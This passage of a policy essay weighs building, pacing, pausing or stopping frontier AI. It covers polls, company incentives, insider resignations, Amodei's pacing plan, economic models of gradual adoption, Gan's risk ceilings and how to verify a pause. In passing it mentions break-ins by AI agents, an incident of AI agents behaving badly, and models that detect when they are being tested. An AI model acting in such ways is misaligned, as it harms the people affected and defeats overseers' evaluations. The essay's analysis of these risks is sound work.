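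| Future of Life Institute, September and October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should people develop superhuman AI? | 64 percent said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable; 5 percent backed fast development without regulation |

The questions in the table are paraphrases. Two of the sponsors wanted the answers they got. The Gallup poll is the most convincing because its sponsor had no obvious wish to find support for slowing down, and 79 percent of its respondents also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But Gallup asked about safety rules, which are much milder than a ban.

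None of these questions mentioned that a delay might lead to deaths. People might well answer differently if they were told that AI would cure Alzheimer's disease, or if they were given Hubinger's estimate of the risk. Many people have also thought little about superintelligence, and answers to unfamiliar questions change easily with the wording. So the polls show that the public has not agreed, but not that an informed public would refuse. On Häggström's view, the lack of agreement is enough, because whoever imposes a risk must get permission.

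AI experts are also a poor stand-in for the public. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 56 percent of 1,013 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of 5,410 American adults.

### "Technically sweet"

At the 1954 hearing that ended his security clearance, Oppenheimer said, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." Scientists argue about what to do with it, he said, only after it works. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) quotes the passage at length. Oppenheimer added that he didn't think anybody had opposed making the atomic bomb, although Joseph Rotblat had left the project over it.

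Geoffrey Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark when people asked why he worked on technology that could be dangerous. In 2015, Hinton said he expected governments to misuse AI, and Nick Bostrom asked him why he continued his work. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He had stopped quoting Oppenheimer by 2023, when he left Google so he could speak freely about the risks.

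Häggström suggests four motives besides curiosity: the belief that someone else will build AI anyway, the belief that one's own company should get there first, confidence that "we can handle it", and commercial pressure. The second motive involves distrust of competitors. In Häggström's account, the founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. The leaders of several AI companies have thus refused to trust a competitor's private judgment about a very dangerous technology, and they should expect other people to refuse to trust theirs.

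The commercial stakes are large too. When the heads of the leading companies endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and many investors responded by selling AI stocks, according to Business Today.

These motives don't refute an argument for building AI. Bostrom's equations give the same launch date whether or not the person solving them owns shares in an AI company, and anyone can check them for mistakes. Critics have motives too, such as fame, donations or the pleasure of having been right early.

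A favorable risk estimate is weaker evidence of safety when only the company has the evidence behind it. Suppose someone thinks a new model has a 50 percent chance of being safe. An independent tester calls 90 percent of safe models safe, but also 10 percent of dangerous ones, so its favorable report raises the chance to 90 percent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1)). A company with money at stake also calls 90 percent of safe models safe, but it calls 60 percent of dangerous ones safe too, perhaps without any dishonesty. Its favorable report raises the chance to only 60 percent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)).

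Even if companies were honest and unbiased, letting each decide alone would skew the result toward building. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If ten companies independently study a system that is too dangerous to build, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe enough, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). The company that builds it will probably be the one that underestimated the danger most.

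### Insiders who leave

By the same reasoning, a warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up by making it. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He also said that people who build AI seriously believe it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, according to The New Indian Express.

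Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His case does not fit skeptics' long-held suspicion that talk of doom is a way to advertise AI as powerful. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right. Sincere people are often wrong, and a researcher who works on one stage of training may not see everything a company does for safety.

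Others had left before Coxon. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril", a phrase Müller (2026) used as a title. News reports later described his reasons as similar to Coxon's, but his letter was about several connected crises, including AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take back anyone's shares.

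Kokotajlo's case bears on his own sincerity, but also on how to interpret other former employees' silence. If criticizing a company can cost them a fortune, they may stay quiet even if they think it is unsafe. Public criticism can be biased in the other direction, since people who think a company is reckless are more likely to leave it and talk to reporters. Hubinger's case partly avoids both problems, because he still works at Anthropic and still says publicly that AI could kill everyone. This suggests that the company tolerates such talk and that someone can believe it and keep working there.

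Insiders in 1945 found it much harder to speak. In an interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg said that Eugene Rabinowitch, a chemist on the bomb project, spent sleepless nights that spring wondering whether to tell the public about the weapon. He kept quiet, and wrote in 1971 that he would have been right to speak. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within two days. Within a week, the heads of the largest AI companies had publicly endorsed slower development, though the break-ins by AI agents that summer had already given them reason to do so.

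Kent concluded from the collider case that people should agree on an acceptable level of risk well before any particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should take part in that decision. Otherwise, scientists who are eager to begin will tend to judge whatever risk they have calculated acceptable. Such experts are hard to find for AI, because many of the people with the best knowledge of the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, and outside reviewers mostly see what those companies choose to show them.

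## Building carefully, slowing down or stopping

People who accept both the promise and the danger of advanced AI still have to choose what to do. A careful company can build it and hope that others take the same care. Governments can help build defenses first, slow the whole industry down, or stop it. The choice depends largely on how much one company can influence its rivals, what people would do with extra time, and whether a halt would end when it should.

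### The race to the top

Dario Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. They believed that a company that built AI carefully could make the whole industry safer, a process Amodei calls a "race to the top". In his November 2026 essay, he writes that competitors can copy safety methods once Anthropic publishes them, and that public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. He also asks people who turn down other companies because they prefer one of Anthropic's responsible practices to tell those companies why. He says that after a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

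Some of the evidence fits this. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government was also pressing companies to publish such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause.

The main objection to building carefully is that safety-minded founders keep adding competitors to the race. Worries about safety helped motivate the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each company made the others hurry. Anthropic had an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google rushed out its own chatbot. Anthropic has since built some of the most capable models, which its competitors now try to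 match.

Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise its competitors' safety standards, but that its lead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. He thinks even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate", so he considers this a bad tradeoff. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.

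Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20 percent without Anthropic, and each year of safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent. If Anthropic's example leads everyone to build safer systems and this cuts the risk by 15 percent, it falls to 17 percent. If Anthropic's competition also makes superintelligence arrive a year sooner, the world loses a year of research and the risk is 18.9 percent (17 ÷ 0.9), which is still an improvement. If superintelligence arrives two years sooner, the risk is 21 percent, which is higher than it would have been without the company. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's example improves safety or how much its competition speeds up AI development.

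Zuckerberg argues that customers and courts already give companies reason to be safe. This is a good argument about ordinary failures, which customers notice, but a much weaker one about catastrophes. If a company worth $1 trillion caused a disaster that killed a million people, and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. The company could pay at most a tenth of that, and after an extinction there would be no court to award damages, so the threat of a lawsuit would give companies much too little reason to prevent such disasters.

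Competition also puts cautious companies at a disadvantage before any harm occurs. 80,000 Hours points out that every week a company holds back a model, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and best researchers.

### Defenses first

In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed that people try to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He calls this differential technological development. For example, a vaccine against a whole family of viruses would ideally exist before anyone can easily design a new virus of that family.

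Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a political program on this idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023), partly in answer to Andreessen's manifesto. He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. He wants people to develop technologies that favor the defender faster, such as air filters that stop infections from spreading indoors and software that programmers can prove secure. He argues that easy defense also protects freedom, and gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to conquer but don't help it conquer others.

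The proposal is appealing because it requires people to give up very little. If a dangerous capability will arrive in five years and the defense against it in seven, the world is exposed for two years. Speeding up the defense by two years closes that gap as well as delaying the capability by two years would, without holding back any technology.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that would be worthwhile either way. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues recommend faster development of technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption by AI.

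Defenses of this kind work best against misuse, where people can partly predict the attack. Air filters would help against an engineered virus whether a cult or an AI system released it. But a superintelligence with the wrong goals could look for weaknesses nobody had thought to defend, so a defense-first program can't replace work on the AI systems themselves. Engineers can change software in days, but refitting the ventilation of millions of buildings would take many years, too long to prevent the disaster Amodei fears within 6 to 12 months.

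### From the 2023 letter to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No company stopped, and Elon Musk, one of the signers, announced his own AI company that July.

Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis did not sign. Hassabis objected that a pause would achieve nothing unless the whole world joined, including China, and that nobody could have monitored it. He also thought a long pause could make things worse, because chips would keep improving and a teenager might end up with the computing power of a data center at home.

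Later in 2023, some people who feared AI held a debate on pausing it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reported that they disagreed on what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help.

Amodei also thought a pause made "little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. In September 2026 he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also shown him how badly a group of AI agents could behave, and he thought a similar incident could have happened at any leading company.

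The signers of the employees' petition of July 2026 included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many signers he had talked to did not want a pause, only the option of slowing down later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatures therefore show how worried the industry is, but they are weak evidence of a revolt against the companies' leaders.

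In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan say the petition relies on three claims: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that the ability to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. They find good support for rapid progress toward automation. They think it is less clear how much automation would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be, but still clear enough to start preparing.

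Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has begun working with outside evaluators.

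The step that requires companies to agree with one another conflicts with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. Such agreements normally harm customers, and a court might not accept safety as an excuse. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks the companies to negotiate a common pacing framework immediately, because AI is likely to move faster than legislation. A law would take longer but carry less legal risk for the companies, because they could obey it without making an agreement with one another.

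In his November essay, Amodei outlined such a law. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and the pace of frontier development as a whole. Anthropic delayed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. After training a model that advances the frontier, it also waits 14 days before letting that model help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

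The length of that wait matters more the faster AI improves. Suppose again that the first generation of models takes twelve months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations take about 24 months without a wait, about 28 if all work stops for 14 days between generations, and about 51 if it stops for 90 days. The last generation takes less than a day to build, but a 90-day wait would still give people three months to study each model before it can build another. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model while they waited.

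Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two to three days. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose much of its lead while the delay hardly changes when the world gets dangerous AI. Anthropic continues its smaller experiments, and its competitors keep working. Google, for example, released four leading models between mid-October and November 18. The best argument for a rule that applies to every company is that a company delaying alone may lose much of its lead without postponing dangerous AI by much.

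Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the biggest companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. That danger is real, and it is a reason to limit officials' powers and let courts review their decisions. But leaving the decision to the companies wouldn't solve the problem, because they could be unaligned too.

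### Learning before scaling up

Economists have studied how quickly society should adopt a technology when nobody yet knows how dangerous it is. Suppose a technology would bring 1 unit of benefit a year for 30 years, but has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case using it brings no benefit and does 100 units of irreversible damage. The expected value of using it now is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 100 = 17. Suppose also that, if the technology is dangerous, a year of study has a 50 percent chance of revealing it. The expected value of waiting is then 0.9 × 29 − 0.05 × 100 = 21.1, so it is better to wait.

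In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman work this out for a technology that many industries can use and some people might misuse. They find that adoption should be gradual and usually speed up over time, since each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. In the example above, doubling both the benefits and the damage doubles the advantage of waiting, from 4.1 units to 8.2. Companies that don't pay for all the harm they cause will adopt the technology too quickly. A single rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough, because mistakes can do much more damage in some industries than in others.

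In their model, people learn as time passes. But much of what people know about AI agents comes from building and running them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. In this model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is too willing to take risks, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm than the public does.

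The best rule is a simple limit. The regulator sets it at the speed it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and changes it as evidence comes in. Suppose it allows 10 units of computing power this year and plans to allow 20 next year if tests go well. A company that knows no more than the regulator will go up to the limit. A company with worrying results from its private tests may stop at 7. The regulator should welcome this, because when a company that is too willing to take risks holds back, the public would want it to hold back too.

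Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives the public a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however willing it is to take risks. They also prove that this is the only such rule a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. This matters because companies have reason to ignore a rule that officials will later want to abandon.

Controlling the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it, though. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred pacing to a pause. Regulators can count chips fairly well, but two models trained with the same computing power may differ greatly in what they can do. Tests measure capability more directly, but some models now detect when they are being tested.

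### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

The AI Futures Project has suggested four ways to slow down the leading companies. The first is a temporary pause in which all computing power goes to customers. The second sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The third requires companies to do their research with models that are nine months old. The fourth lets independent assessors cap the existential risk each company may create, say at 1 percent a month.

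A cap promises to limit the danger, but a country that fears its rivals will also want to limit the delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a regulator can promise both. Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, he separates the danger of having a technology from the danger of developing it. State hazard adds up for as long as a model is in the world, while the total step hazard depends only on how far capability advances, however long that takes. The hazard in any month is

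(h + k × v) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard of the current model, v is the speed at which capability is growing, k is the step hazard for each unit of growth, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one.

Under the formula, slowing down raises a company's total risk if safety research achieves nothing. S stays at zero, and the slower company takes the same steps but spends more months with each dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, a version of the minimum-shares rule would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in that case.

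The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. According to the AI Futures Project, this takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Three-quarters of that risk falls in the last three months. Gan sets the ceiling at about 4.8 percent a month for the three leading companies together. The deadline allows every milestone to arrive up to 12 months late, which is about how long a rival would need to catch up.

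Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times (2^5.8 ≈ 57). Even if all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take about 17 months. The deadline leaves 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 ÷ 30), no rule can both meet the deadline and keep the hazard under the ceiling.

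Gan's plan of spending a year on safety research alone, then developing models at the original pace while all spare computing power still goes to safety, can keep both promises if safety research is productive enough. The result depends on the lowest productivity that the regulator can't rule out:

| Lowest productivity, compared with the scenario's | Can the regulator promise both? | Customers' loss over five years |
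|---|---|---|
| Below 57 percent | No, under any rule | – |
| 57 to 69 percent | Unknown | – |
| 69 percent | Yes | 13 percent of the value of AI services |
| 100 percent | Yes | 4.1 percent |

At 69 percent productivity, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers get nothing for the first two and a half years, and the total loss is only 13 percent because AI services become so much more valuable later. A real company would have no revenue during those years, so somebody else would have to pay for the work. At 100 percent productivity, the cheapest plan spends only seven and a half months exclusively on safety and also leaves a risk of about 8 percent.

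Thirty months at the highest permitted hazard would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The plan is less risky than full speed only because its hazard stays well below that limit most of the time.

Gan's results also bear on Bostrom's advice to hurry toward superintelligence and pause just before using it widely. In the scenario, a one-year pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, leaves a 15 percent risk, and starting the pause later never lowers it. Waiting lowers the risk noticeably only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and much of the earlier knowledge goes out of date. Under both assumptions, the best time to start is after nine months, which leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for starting at once. So delaying the pause may do little to reduce the risk, and a company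 that waits too long will be studying a model that is already dangerous.

A regulator who accepted the model would want to measure how productive safety research is before promising anything.

### The case for stopping

David Krueger, who wants an indefinite moratorium, told Nolan that it is "insane" to let AI improve itself and to give it control unless it is clearly aligned. Slowing down isn't enough if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and the extra time wouldn't change that.

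Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, used to favor narrow technical rules. He told the DealBook Summit in November 2026 that companies had blocked such rules for years and a "more blunt intervention" was now necessary. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he proposed an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Under his proposal, companies could still sell their existing models and develop narrow ones, such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Meanwhile, they could fix flaws in their models and help secure critical infrastructure.

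These exceptions partly answer the argument that delay would lead to more deaths. Hendrycks added that the leading companies, apart from Google, have very few people working on health care, and some have one or none. That is a fair reply to companies that justify their haste with cures. But Amodei expects the cures to come from general systems that do the work of many scientists. This pause would prevent those systems, so today's staffing is weak evidence of what patients would lose.

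Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a much broader halt, under a treaty covering advanced AI, the computing power behind it and research into better algorithms. They have suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Although the treaty would have no end date, Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a long delay in which genetic engineering might produce people clever enough to build it safely.

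How long a pause should last depends on how fast safety research progresses. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and people want it below 5 percent. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, a pause of a little over three years is enough. If it removes a tenth each year, the pause has to last about 22 years. Amodei's pacing fits the faster rate, and a treaty with no end date fits the slower rate or an even slower one.

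*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China together pause frontier research for a couple of years while existing models continue to spread through the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor's *View* that its members are "not exactly de-growthers". The article agrees that today's AI could drive years of growth, but compares the plan to a fairy tale in which the world's leaders set aside politics and greed.

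The money at stake makes a pause harder. According to Axios, roughly 40 percent of the American stock market's value in July 2026 depended on expectations about AI. A pause would let companies keep their present revenue, but investors have paid for much more than that, and they could lose a great deal of money even if nobody lost access to any AI system.

Joe Carlsmith replies to people who admit that AI might destroy humanity but reject any serious restraint. In the cases where survival requires slowing down, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". He wants governments to prepare now so that they can stop AI development if the evidence gets worse. Within a country, he would make it illegal for developers to proceed until a neutral party had certified their case for safety, as regulators do for nuclear power plants. But he warns that a complete shutdown could stop the alignment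 research it was meant to allow time for, and he opposes giving up on that research to campaign for a halt.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If campaigners fail and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to them. The campaign could also divide the public, turn some supporters violent, or lead companies to play down the risks and push safety researchers aside.

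Slowing or stopping AI development could also drive developers underground or to less careful countries, and an exemption for national security could shift research from companies to armies. In the meantime, the world would remain exposed to dangers that better AI might have removed.

These objections apply very differently to different kinds of pause, as Bostrom himself points out:

| Who pauses | Advantage | Main danger |
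|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, while it is ahead | Needs no regulator, and ends when a competitor catches up | Lasts only a few months if the race is close |
| All companies in one country, by law | Can last longer | Secret military work, or a pause that outlasts its purpose |
| All countries, by agreement | Could stop the work everywhere | Cheating, or a permanent and oppressive system of enforcement |

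Of the possible pauses, Bostrom prefers the leading developer's, but it is also the smallest. He thinks the United States and China might manage an intermediate pause, in which both would stop their large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centers are idle.

He shares Hassabis' worry about an overhang, in which chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause and AI leaps ahead when it ends. If the available computing power doubles every six months, developers would have 16 times as much after a two-year pause. Gan finds that an overhang can sometimes lower the risk. In his scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers it by almost 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the company later gets through the most dangerous stages faster. But he assumes that one big leap is no more dangerous than many small steps over the same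 distance. If people need time to adjust to each step, the leap could be much worse. A government could reduce the overhang by also limiting chip production, or by letting developers resume gradually.

The most serious objection is that a temporary pause might become permanent. Bostrom compares this to standing at the edge of cold water and repeatedly deciding to swim a little later. If a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent but had a 15 percent chance of never ending, the chance of reaching a good future with superintelligence would fall from 80 percent to about 77 (0.85 × 0.9). The pause would improve that chance only if its probability of becoming permanent were below about 11 percent. Someone who would be content with the world as it is can accept a higher probability, because people would still be alive under a permanent pause. To someone who thinks superintelligence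 is the only route to a very good future, a permanent pause could itself be an existential catastrophe.

Some opponents of a pause argue that a field can lose momentum even without a ban. Investors leave, experts retire and suppliers close. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, and no supersonic airliner has carried paying passengers since Concorde retired in 2003. But neither program made enough money to survive without government support. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, and companies would keep selling it under most proposed pauses. The genetic engineers who paused in 1974 went back to work within months. An industry with paying customers would probably recover from a two-year pause. After a generation-long ban, much of the knowledge might survive only on paper, and voters who had grown up with the ban might see no reason to end it.

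Bostrom also says that a failed campaign for a pause might still have benefits, such as more money for safety research, which governments and companies could find more acceptable than a pause.

### Surveillance and verification

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied to Hendrycks at the DealBook Summit that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This seems exaggerated for a short pause, because inspectors could monitor the few data centers big enough for the largest training runs without monitoring personal computers.

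Hodak's objection becomes much stronger over time. If training keeps getting more efficient at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about three chips in ten years. A government would then have to either monitor very small groups of people or stop the research that makes training more efficient, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, which would mean policing what scientists work on and publish. The indefinite bans would therefore need the most intrusive enforcement, which a pause of a few years could probably avoid.

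Countries also need to know whether the others are keeping their word. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI advises the US government on AI risk, think a treaty has no chance in the Senate. They expect an agreement only after an AI disaster, such as a month-long blackout that kills two million people, frightens the American and Chinese presidents into a deal. But Jeremie Harris told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States does not yet have the technology to confirm that China has stopped. That is a reason to develop the technology before a disaster, as Fist and Khan recommend.

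A complete halt would be easier to check than a slowdown, because an idle data center uses little electricity and inspectors can see that it is idle. During a slowdown, data centers would keep running, and outsiders can't see what the chips are computing. Even someone inside may struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since both involve training and testing models. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help with that in American companies, but China is unlikely to admit them to its laboratories.

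In January 2025, Buterin suggested that makers of AI chips build in a switch, so that large systems would keep running only if several international bodies signed an approval each week. Those bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two by withholding their signatures. The same signatures would work for everyone, so no country could keep its own machines running while switching off a rival's. However, the plan would cover only chips with the switch, and AI companies already own millions without it.
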